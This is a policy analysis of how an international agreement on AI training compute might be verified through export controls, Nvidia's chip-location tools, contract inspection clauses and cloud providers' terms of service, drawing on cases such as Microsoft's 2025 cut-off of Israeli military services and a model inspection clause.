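The nine removals suggest that a company can get the penalty lifted by passing a check. This matters because a company has little reason to cooperate if the penalty will stay in place anyway. The removals are not evidence that the deadlines worked, because they came in the same rule that accompanied the deadlines.

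The 2004 agreement set no deadlines, but it improved access for a time. By 2022 the Bureau had had so much trouble with uncooperative governments that it rewrote its rules. An agreement on procedures was apparently not enough by itself, and it probably helps to specify in advance what the penalty is and when it will apply.

The penalty falls on the company even when its government is to blame. The Bureau acknowledges in its rule that a company may pose a risk because of circumstances "outside of its own control". The company can lobby its government to let the inspectors in, and a large chip maker might succeed. But a government in a trade dispute might accept a few companies' losses rather than admit inspectors. An AI verifier would have the same difficulty if a government told its companies to keep inspectors out.

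Even a successful check has limited value for an agreement on AI. Inspectors ask to see the goods or documents that account for them, and a company that can produce neither may be placed on the Unverified List. This is a good way to find out whether chips are still where they are supposed to be, but it reveals almost nothing about what they have been used to compute.

### Data centres that apply for trusted status

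The Bureau obtains much more information through its Validated End User programme, which lets approved buyers receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The programme began in 2007 and originally covered China and India. In October 2024 the Bureau added a version for data centres (Federal Register, 2024).

An applicant must list its current and potential customers, unless a law or a similarly exceptional circumstance prevents it. It must also describe its dealings with organisations on American sanctions lists, its physical and computer security, its network, its plans for logging and monitoring, and how much computing power its various uses require. The applicant's government must give the United States assurances that the technology will be safe and secure.

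The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a signed statement in which the applicant "agrees to allow on-site reviews by U.S. Government officials". This clause was still in the regulations in late June 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that tracks them.

Once approved, the data centre sends the Bureau a report every six months with an inventory of the chips it has received, an account of how it is using its computing power, and a list of its customers and what each does with that power. It may not move chips to another site in the country unless the site is its own and the Bureau has authorised it.

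Of all the export conditions, these come closest to what Baker and colleagues want from a verification regime, because the operator declares both its chips and their uses. However, the operator may know only what its customers choose to tell it about those uses. Inspectors can review the operator's records, but they could miss a misleading description if nobody examines the customer's code or models.

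Data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could apply, but those in China could not, because the programme excludes countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only ten applications. It promised on its website to name each approved data centre and its location in the regulations. Other governments can therefore see which sites are covered, though they do not receive the reports.

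The US government can change, suspend or revoke an approval. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was removing Intel's Dalian company and the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK hynix from the older part of the programme. A company that gives the Bureau detailed information about its business therefore gets no lasting right to buy chips in return.

Access can also end if the government loosens export rules. If a chip no longer needs a licence for the country where it is, the conditions attached to it lapse, although the Bureau may still review records of earlier shipments. So a president who relaxed chip controls as part of a trade deal would also end some of the inspections, perhaps without intending to.

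### Conditions that Nvidia adds

*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Bureau rule on Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Since 19 November 2026, an overseas data centre has needed an American licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027.

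An H100 scores about 15,800 points on the Commerce Department's usual measure, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is a small share of the chips in a large data centre. But by a rough calculation, a customer could use that many to reach 10²⁴ operations, the lowest proposed training ceiling, in about six weeks. The rule was not designed to enforce such a ceiling, and would not cover some training runs that a strict agreement would prohibit.

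Nvidia plans to apply the rule worldwide and has added conditions of its own. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer cloud companies that buy its chips and rent them out, must use its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that Nvidia will also send its own inspectors to customers' sites. Faisal relays a report that neoclouds must give Nvidia lists of their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates them any chips. Nvidia declined to comment on that report.

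Fleet Intelligence locates chips using server data and message travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Travel time limits how far away a chip can be because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip answers a message within one millisecond, the round trip was at most about 200 km, so the chip must be within about 100 km of the server that sent the message. A slow answer proves much less, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

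Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. They can therefore detect a chip's move from Malaysia to Beijing, but not a move across town to an undeclared data centre.

Nvidia announced the requirement one day before two House committees interviewed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and gave no start date. It had good reason to look cooperative that week, and may be less strict with its customers once Congress loses interest. Nvidia wrote these conditions and can drop them. Whether anyone else could enforce them against its customers depends on contract law.

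### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for tracking exported advanced chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, statements by the companies, and signals that reveal a chip's location.

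The department would choose among these options, which differ greatly in strength. A statement by the company is close to a promise, whereas a chip's response to a timed signal is evidence that is harder for the company to fake. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) criticises the inspection option in the version of the Act that a House committee passed in March. That version provides for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so a cheating company could move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point is sound. The IAEA's inspectors had a right to enter the Portsmouth centrifuge halls without warning to prevent this kind of concealment.

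The chip industry has questioned whether tracking would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately, though not in writing, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia has since announced that it will track chips at some of its foreign customers, which makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible.

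The bill was close to passing in early December. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval the sponsors needed before releasing the text. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocate of the measures, gives at least a couple of them up to a 65% chance of passing.

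The Act would make tracking a legal requirement, so Nvidia could no longer drop it at will. Foreign buyers would still accept tracking by choosing to buy the chips. The table compares what each condition can reveal.

| Condition | Where the chips are | What they compute |
|---|---|---|
| End-use check | Yes, on the day of the visit | Almost nothing |
| Validated End User programme for data centres | Yes, through half-yearly inventories and on-site reviews | Only what the operator reports about each customer |
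| Licence for renting chips to Chinese companies | Only for data centres that apply | No, though it may reveal large Chinese customers |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | To within about 20 miles at best | Probably not, though server data may show how busy they are |
| Chip Security Act, if it passes | Yes, by a method that the Commerce Department chooses | No |

Most of these conditions are about location because their main purpose is to keep chips out of China.

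### Chips outside the conditions

Chips that stay in the United States need no export licence, so none of these conditions apply to an American company that trains a model there, however large the model. This is probably the most serious gap for an agreement meant to bind the leading American developers.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, so it seems to miss chips that are already abroad and stay where they are. Software can cover some existing chips. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000, but that is only about half a percent of the roughly 20 million AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate.

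Smugglers avoid access conditions attached to licences or trusted status because they apply for neither. Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally. In March the Justice Department charged three people with diverting American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarises an American news report. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian companies while federal investigators look into whether chips were unlawfully rerouted.

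Location tracking could help here if operators had a duty to keep their chips responding to location checks. If a chip stopped responding, that would then be grounds for a visit. Without that duty, a lack of response could just mean that the chip had broken or that the operator had switched it off.

### When there is nothing left to withhold

An access condition is useful only while the buyer wants the product and the seller is allowed to supply it. Both are in doubt in China. The US government still licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 chips there case by case, but Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling them and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. The AI Overwatch Act, which Scott also agreed to attach to the defence bill, would ban sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18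 months.

There is a good case for such a ban if the aim is to slow Chinese AI development. But a ban also gives up a way of inspecting Chinese data centres, because the United States can no longer offer chips to companies in return for admitting inspectors. It also pushes Chinese companies towards chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which come with no American conditions. Another of the bills in Congress, the MATCH Act, is meant to slow those suppliers too, by restricting sales and servicing of the foreign machines that make advanced chips. If it worked, Chinese buyers would need American chips for longer, and the United States could still offer them in exchange for access.

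Governments can also bargain away access conditions. The 2004 agreement on visits to China came out of trade talks that also covered American anti-dumping law, and later talks could weaken inspections in exchange for something else. Pressure can also come from within the United States. Last year Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove an earlier chip bill from the defence package. Steinhauser expects some bargaining between Congress and President Trump over the current measures too.

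### An inspector with its own interests

The Commerce Department both approves chip sales and checks whether buyers keep to the terms. A finding that many chips had gone missing would embarrass the officials who approved the sales. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that members of Congress want more oversight of how the department has handled export policy. Nash writes that documents show the administration approved very large sales of chips to Chinese companies.

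Foreign companies worry about the customer lists that data centres give the US government when they join the Validated End User programme, because some of those customers may compete with American companies. The programme gives a data centre's own government no right to see what the inspectors find, or to send inspectors to an American data centre in return.

This makes export conditions a poor basis for an agreement between rivals. China would have no reason to trust the Commerce Department's assurance that chips in the Gulf were running only permitted work, and the department would have no duty to share its evidence. A licence could instead require the buyer to admit inspectors from an international body, and the United States would still withhold chips from buyers that refused. China could then see findings from a more neutral source, but it would still depend on the United States to withhold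 the chips.

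## Who can enforce an inspection clause in a compute contract

A chipmaker could require buyers to admit inspectors as a term of sale, without waiting for a government to make this a licence condition. Under the rule called privity of contract, normally only the chipmaker and the buyer could enforce that term, and it would bind nobody else.

In a hypothetical case, a chipmaker sells 10,000 H100s to a data-centre operator, which leases them all to an AI developer. The sale contract contains one sentence on inspections: "The operator will admit inspectors from the Inspectorate." The Inspectorate is an international body that enforces a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations on any training run. When its inspectors arrive, the developer refuses to let them near its servers. At 40% of their top speed, the chips could reach the ceiling in about a month, so the Inspectorate has a few weeks to get in.

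Real supply chains look much like this. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to use American data centres that the cloud company CoreWeave equips with Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026).

### The chipmaker's claim

The chipmaker can sue the operator, which promised the chipmaker that it would give the inspectors access. The operator might reply that it did so by letting them into the building. The clause doesn't specify what they may examine, so a court could accept that defence.

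The chipmaker may not want to sue a large customer. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, and Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) describes a deal that requires Nvidia to buy, through 2032, any capacity CoreWeave's customers don't use. If Nvidia made CoreWeave cut off a developer, Nvidia might have to pay for the idle chips.

Chipmakers ask for audit rights to protect their revenue. Nvidia's standard software licence (2026) lets Nvidia or an independent auditor check that a customer is following its terms. The customer must keep records until three years after the agreement ends, and must pay for the audit if it has underpaid by more than 5%. But Nvidia alone decides whether to audit, and audits normally take place no more than once a year, so a month-long training run could easily fall between two of them.

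### Reaching the developer

The developer signed a lease with the operator and has no contract with the chipmaker, so it has no duty to admit inspectors unless the operator copied that duty into the lease. Nvidia's licence passes on its own terms in this way, by requiring customers to make enforceable agreements with their users that are at least as protective as the licence. Even if the operator had included the duty in the lease, only the operator could sue the developer, unless the lease also gave rights to the chipmaker or the Inspectorate.

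A real lease may favour the developer much more. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, bars CoreWeave from looking at or disclosing OpenAI's data except where the law or a public authority requires it. CoreWeave can suspend the service only on a few grounds, such as unpaid bills, an injunction that expressly requires suspension, or a binding demand from a regulator with authority over it. It cannot terminate the contract on the ground that OpenAI uses the service unlawfully. The published text, which is partly redacted, gives outside inspectors no rights.

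If our operator had a lease like that, it would have promised access to the chipmaker and secrecy to the developer. It would have to break one promise, probably the one that would cost less to break.

Large customers already insist that suppliers pass duties on to subcontractors when those duties protect the customer. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, requires any subcontractor to expressly accept all of CoreWeave's applicable obligations. An inspection duty could be passed on in the same way, but a party with bargaining power would have to want it.

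### Can the Inspectorate sue?

The Inspectorate did not sign the contract, so it can sue the operator only as a third-party beneficiary. American courts often follow section 302 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an outsider can enforce a promise only if two conditions are met. First, giving the outsider a right to performance must be appropriate to carry out the parties' intention. Second, either keeping the promise must pay off a debt that the person receiving the promise owes the outsider, or the circumstances must show that this person intended the outsider to benefit. Anyone else who stands to gain is an "incidental beneficiary" and has no claim.

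The chipmaker owes the Inspectorate no money, so the Inspectorate would have to show that the chipmaker meant to benefit it. The operator could argue that the chipmaker wanted to reassure governments, and that the inspectors were only a means to that end. The Inspectorate has a decent answer, because the clause names it and gives access to nobody else. But it would have to win that argument before a court considered whether to order access.

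English law offers an easier route. The *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* reformed the privity rule, as the Lord Chancellor's Department explains in its notes on the Act. An outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term purports to give the outsider a benefit, unless in the second case the contract shows that the parties did not intend the outsider to be able to enforce it. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, but the outsider need not exist yet, so companies could sign inspection clauses before governments had set up an inspectorate. The outsider gets the same remedies as a party. However, both CoreWeave contracts are under New York law, and Nvidia's licence is under Delaware law.

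A clause that carries out a government programme faces a further difficulty in the United States. In *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County*, a 2011 U.S. Supreme Court case, drug makers had signed standard agreements with the federal health department that capped their prices for clinics and hospitals serving the poor. Santa Clara County, which ran some of these facilities, sued nine companies for overcharging. The agreements named such facilities as recipients of the discounts, and an appeals court let the case go ahead.

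The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. The agreements only repeated duties that Congress had already imposed and had left the department to enforce. Suing over the contract therefore amounted to enforcing the statute, which the county had no right to do. The California Supreme Court had similarly held in *Martinez v. Socoma* that people meant to gain from a government programme were only incidental beneficiaries of the contracts, because nothing in them made the contractors liable to those people.

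*Astra* would not necessarily bar the Inspectorate from suing. The two companies in our sale contract can negotiate its terms, whereas the drug agreements in *Astra* were government forms. The court also left open whether an agency could expressly authorise outsiders to sue. *Astra* would be more likely to bar the suit if Congress required inspections and the chipmaker just copied the statutory wording into its contracts.

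### Hosting contracts that admit an outsider

European banks already have contracts that let a non-signatory inspect a data centre. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which governs the technology that financial firms depend on, requires contracts for critical services to give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. A question submitted to EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, called the word "unrestricted" very troublesome. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) adds rules on what a financial firm must assess when critical services are subcontracted.

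These regulators do not have to rely on contract law. The European Union gives an overseer the power to inspect the most critical suppliers and to fine those that resist. The fine can reach 1% of average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months, which adds up to about 0.5% of a year's turnover. But the supplier has at least 30 days to comply before fines begin, and our developer could finish its run in that time. Outside the EU, the overseer needs the supplier's consent to inspect a site, and the host country must not object.

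### What a court could order, and how soon

Damages compensate for a loss, and it is hard to say what the Inspectorate has lost, because the information it missed has no market price. The chipmaker has probably lost nothing. Either could prove a breach and receive only a token sum. Contracts often limit damages as well. Nvidia's licence caps most claims at what Nvidia received for the software in the previous twelve months, or at $100 if the software was free.

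Money is a poor substitute for access, so a court would have good reason to order the operator to admit the inspectors. That order might achieve little if it bound only the operator, since the developer may hold the passwords and encryption keys. Ordering the operator to suspend the developer's service until the inspection takes place would be more useful. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI would allow a suspension if an injunction expressly required it.

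Terminating the sale contract would do little, because the operator already has the chips, and it might even end the operator's duty to admit inspectors. The chipmaker could instead refuse to sell the operator more chips, which would require no lawsuit. It could also withdraw its software. Nvidia's licence gives a customer 30 days to fix most breaches. If the customer fails to do so, Nvidia can terminate the licence, and the customer must then destroy its copies of the software.

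Arbitration, in which the parties choose private judges, works better across borders than going to court. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries generally have to enforce foreign arbitration awards. The operator's government might still object on public policy grounds, and the Inspectorate would need a court's help if the operator ignored the award.

The times below are rough estimates, apart from the 30-day period in Nvidia's licence.

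| Remedy | Likely time | Use against a month-long training run |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent court order | Days to several weeks | Could be in time |
| Emergency arbitration | Two to four weeks, plus enforcement | Might be in time |
| Final arbitration award | One to two years, plus enforcement | Too late |
| Final court judgment, with appeals | Two to six years | Too late |
| Termination of a software licence | At least 30 days after notice | Probably too late |
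| Refusal to sell more chips | Immediate, but felt at the next order | Does not stop chips already installed |
| Refusal of software updates | Months before performance suffers | Almost none |

Santa Clara County's case, docketed in 2005, ended in 2011. A Massachusetts charity sued a bank in September 2008. The court did not rule that the charity was a third-party beneficiary until October 2011, and it had still not decided whether the bank broke the contract.

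Someone could delete evidence such as a training log in minutes, and might do so without meaning to cheat. CoreWeave, for example, has to apply a "zero retention policy" to OpenAI's data, subject to the law. Nvidia's licence lets either side seek an urgent order in any jurisdiction, and the Inspectorate would need the same right just to stop deletion.

### How the clause can disappear

Under section 311 of the Restatement, the chipmaker and the operator can usually agree to delete the clause until the Inspectorate sues to enforce it, materially changes its position in reliance on it, or accepts it at the request of either party. Illinois adopted this rule in *Olson v. Etheridge* (Casebriefs). In *Biggins v. Shore*, Pennsylvania kept an older rule that gives stronger protection to someone who receives a promise as a gift.

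In England, the two companies need the Inspectorate's consent to change the term once the Inspectorate has told the operator that it accepts the term. They also need consent if the Inspectorate has relied on the term and the operator knew this or should have foreseen it. But the 1999 Act lets the companies agree in the contract that they can change it without consent. The Inspectorate might never find out, because the contract may be confidential. CoreWeave and OpenAI agreed to keep even the existence of theirs confidential, though CoreWeave later published a redacted version in a securities filing.

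If the chipmaker ignored several refusals, the operator could also argue that the chipmaker had waived its rights under the clause. Both CoreWeave contracts provide that failing to enforce a right does not waive it. Without such a term, a waiver by the chipmaker could also hurt the Inspectorate, because the 1999 Act lets the operator use many of its defences against the chipmaker against a third party too.

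If the operator sells the chips, the buyer has not agreed to admit inspectors. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta let it sell servers reserved for them after a breach, in some circumstances. CoreWeave must first remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information, so a sale could both end the inspection duty and destroy the evidence. An inspection duty in the software licence might last longer, because a customer cannot transfer Nvidia's licence without permission and the buyer would need a licence of its own.

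An inspection clause is harder to enforce if the operator becomes insolvent. A bankrupt operator can often abandon a burdensome contract, leaving the other party with a claim for money that may never be paid. Its lenders might also sell the chips. Some operators borrow heavily to buy equipment. CoreWeave, for example, arranged a $2.6 billion loan to buy and maintain equipment for its OpenAI contract. A lender with security over an operator's chips would care about their price and have little reason to look for a buyer who accepted inspections.

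### A stronger clause

A better version of the clause would read:

1. Within 48 hours of a written request, the operator must give the Inspectorate access to the site, the chips and their activity logs.
2. The parties intend the Inspectorate to benefit from this clause and to enforce it in its own name, whether or not any law or licence also requires inspections.
3. Before anyone uses the chips, the operator must obtain that user's signature to this clause. No secrecy term in a lease overrides it.
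4. The operator and every user must keep activity logs for two years and send an encrypted copy to an independent custodian each day.
5. If a user refuses access for 72 hours, the operator must suspend its use of the chips until the inspection takes place.
6. Anyone who refuses access must pay the Inspectorate an agreed sum for each day of refusal.
7. The Inspectorate and everyone bound by this clause accept emergency arbitration within seven days of a dispute, and may ask any court for an urgent order. Any suspension continues meanwhile.
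8. This clause survives the end of the sale contract. Nobody may amend or waive it without the Inspectorate's written consent, and the parties ask the Inspectorate to accept it now by countersigning.
9. The operator must not sell, lend or pledge the chips until the new holder or lender has signed this clause.

The direct right in point 2 addresses the section 302 test and presents the duty as the companies' own promise, which should reduce the risk from *Astra*. The parties could also adopt the principles in *Third Party Rights*, published by UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that works on private law. Those principles let parties give an outsider a right by express or implied agreement. The daily payment removes the need to prove a loss, although a court may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment.

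Suspension is probably the most valuable addition. It takes effect within five days of a request, without a lawsuit, when our developer would still be several weeks from the ceiling. Developers would strongly oppose it, because a mistaken request could halt an expensive training run. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave gives OpenAI nearly the opposite protection. The seven-day arbitration might make suspension easier to accept, particularly if the Inspectorate had to pay for mistaken requests.

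### What drafting cannot fix

The clause works only if companies are willing to sign it. A chipmaker that insists on it may lose sales to one that doesn't, and it can leave the clause out of its next contract. The operator also has to carry out the suspension, even though the customer pays its bills. If the operator and the customer work together to keep inspectors out, the Inspectorate still has to go to court.

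Point 9 would make an unauthorised sale a breach, but it would not bind a thief or a buyer who had never agreed to it. The parties also cannot contract out of insolvency law, and a contract cannot recover records that the developer falsified or never made.

The data centre's host government could also forbid the operator to admit foreign inspectors. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI excuses failures caused by "government actions or restrictions" that the company cannot reasonably get around. If the inspection clause left out that excuse, the operator might have to pay damages for refusing entry, but a local court would be very unlikely to order it to break the law.

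## Cloud terms of service as a basis for monitoring AI workloads

A cloud provider already has access to its data centres because it runs the machines that its customers rent. Its contract with each customer bans certain uses and lets it cut the customer off. If providers applied such terms to AI training, a verifier might learn about large training runs without sending inspectors to every developer. In September 2025, Microsoft enforced its terms against a powerful customer in a case concerning surveillance, disabling some of the services it had sold to Israel's military.

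### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* alleged that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The investigation, conducted with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, drew on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said the military had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians through its services.

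Microsoft had already investigated once. In May, Microsoft (2025) reported that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that nobody had opened the ministry's content, because the company's privacy commitments ruled that out. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including records of how much storage the ministry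 used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

Business records seem to be more useful for confirming a specific suspicion than for raising one. Microsoft probably had many of the relevant records in May, when it found nothing wrong, but by August reporters had told it what to look for. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* also attributes Microsoft's action to outside journalism and the legal review that followed.

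Microsoft also had a commercial reason not to investigate too closely. According to +972 Magazine, internal documents from 2023 included an estimate that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

### What the cut-off achieved

Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but kept supplying it with other products. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms.

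By then, Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the August article, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian's report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. The Associated Press asked Microsoft how it would stop the military from shifting the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not answer, according to SecurityWeek. An Israeli security official told the AP that Microsoft's decision had not damaged the military's operations.

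An AI developer would find it harder to switch providers. It could copy a half-trained model to another provider fairly quickly, but it would also need thousands of available chips there, connected closely enough to work together. Losing its cluster for a few weeks could therefore seriously harm the developer, even if it lost no data.

The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) relays reports that the head of Microsoft Israel and several managers in its governance division left after an internal investigation. Microsoft had looked into whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about what the ministry was doing. A verifier that relied on a provider's reports would face the same risk of incomplete disclosure, because the staff who know a customer best are often the ones who sell to it.

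Microsoft's final summary did not change its findings. The company promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, and gave employees a new way to report misuse anonymously. The Decoder reported that Israel's defence ministry had moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google. Those companies had agreed to build data centres in Israel under a programme called Nimbus, partly to keep government data out of the reach of foreign regulators. EFF, an American digital rights group, wrote to both companies about their human rights commitments, and neither gave a substantive answer.

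Foreign law seems to have worried Israeli officials more than Microsoft's terms did. In a 2022 opinion quoted by +972 Magazine, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that European laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. In December 2026, two advocacy groups filed a privacy complaint against Microsoft in the Netherlands over data they linked to an Israeli government app used by Palestinians (i24NEWS, *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians*, 2026). A regulator with legal powers may be able to examine content that Microsoft would not let its own investigators open.

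### What the standard terms allow

The three largest cloud providers have broadly similar terms. The table compares Amazon Web Services' customer agreement and acceptable-use policy, Microsoft's account of its own rules, and Google's acceptable-use policy and privacy commitments.

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Illegal activity, serious harm, attacks on computer systems | Unlawful harm to people, mass surveillance of civilians | Illegal activity, violence, attacks on its services |
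| Response to a breach | May investigate, and may suspend service immediately on notice | Investigated and disabled services in 2025 | May suspend or terminate service |
| Customer content | No access except to run the service or obey the law | Not opened in this type of investigation | Processed only as the agreement allows |

Neither Amazon nor Google bans training runs above a certain size. But both ban illegal activity, so if a country capped the size of training runs by law, a customer that exceeded the cap there would also breach its cloud contract.

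Amazon could add a ceiling of its own very quickly. Its agreement lets it change the terms by posting a new version on its website, and customers accept the change by continuing to use the service. Amazon could remove the ceiling just as quickly, and a verifier could not sue to stop it because the agreement rules out almost all third-party rights.

Amazon's agreement makes it easier for a government to have a customer removed than to find out what that customer is doing. Amazon may terminate a contract immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", but it may disclose the customer's content only if the law or a binding order requires it, and it must normally tell the customer.

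### Telling an outsider

None of these terms provides for reports to an outside verifier. Amazon promises not to disclose a customer's content to any government or third party unless the law requires it. Microsoft's data protection addendum also allows disclosure when the customer directs it, so a willing developer could tell Microsoft to share its records.

A reporting clause would not be hard to write. The rules for Amazon Business, Amazon's purchasing service for organisations, allow the company to report suspected lawbreaking to the police or "other appropriate third parties". A cloud version could authorise the provider to tell a named verifier how many chips each customer rents and for how long.

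In the United States, such a clause would have to comply with the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act generally prohibits companies that offer communication, storage or computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications to anyone. They may volunteer other customer records, such as names and billing details, to anyone other than an American government agency, but to an agency only in a few circumstances, such as emergencies.

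The Act would allow Amazon to send a list of its largest chip rentals to a private or international verifier, but not freely to CAISI. With the customer's consent, Amazon could send the list to either and could also disclose content, which makes the Act less of an obstacle. A clear clause in a contract between two large companies would probably count as consent. It is less certain how the Act applies to model weights, or to a data centre that a provider builds for a single developer and does not offer to the public.

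### Recognising a training run from outside

Cloud providers keep many records besides their customers' content. Google's cloud privacy notice lists charges, payments, and the identifiers and attributes of the resources customers use. Any provider has to know which chips it has rented to whom, and it can measure the chips' electricity use and the traffic between them.

Rental records alone can rule out some violations. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that developers use for some training. A thousand H100s running at top speed for 30 days could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. If an agreement set a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations, the provider could show that this customer had not reached it on those chips, without knowing what the chips were used for.

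With 10,000 chips the maximum rises to 5 × 10²⁵, and the provider can no longer tell from the records alone whether the customer complied. The customer would exceed the ceiling if it used all the chips for one training run and averaged more than about a fifth of top speed. It would comply if it used them for many smaller jobs or to answer its own users' questions. The provider needs other signals to distinguish these uses.

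| What the provider can observe | What it suggests about training | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder and payment | Who is responsible | Shell companies and resellers |
| Chip type, number and rental period | The most computation the customer could have done | Rentals from other providers |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy, regular exchanges suggest that they are training one model | Other scientific computing can look similar |
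| Traffic to the internet | Little of it suggests that the chips are not serving users | Batch jobs also need little |
| Power use | Sharp rises and falls in step suggest one large job | The customer can run dummy work to smooth them |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that information of this kind, most of which providers already have, can reveal the type of a workload and how much computation it used. Reinforcement learning has made the type of workload harder to identify, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time generating answers and can look to the provider like a model that is serving users.

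Detecting cryptocurrency mining is a precedent for recognising one type of workload. Weiss (2023) reported that Google was confident enough in its detection tools to offer some customers up to $1 million if someone used their accounts for mining without permission. But detection also produces false alarms. In *Project repeatedly suspended*, a thread on a Google forum, a customer complains that Google suspended a hobby project four times, apparently because its pattern of use resembled mining. Support staff could only suggest rereading the acceptable-use policy.

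A classifier that is highly accurate in the laboratory could still flag many more innocent customers than violators. Suppose it catches 99% of forbidden training runs and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, and that one rental in a thousand hides a forbidden run. Among 100,000 rentals, it would catch 99 of the 100 violations and flag 999 innocent customers, about ten for each real case. It might do worse in practice, because much of the research on classifying workloads uses records from academic clusters, whose users had no reason to disguise their jobs.

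If the ceiling is high enough to cover only customers who rent 10,000 or more advanced chips at once, there would be so few that a verifier could follow up on every one and would hardly need a classifier. With a lower ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, it would have many more customers to consider, and false alarms would become a burden.

### When the provider cannot look inside

Confidential computing further limits what a cloud provider can see of the workloads it hosts. The chip keeps the customer's data encrypted in transit and blocks the provider's software from the part of the machine where the work happens. Nvidia has offered this since the H100. In this mode, the H100 also turns off its performance counters, which otherwise show in detail how a program uses the chip.

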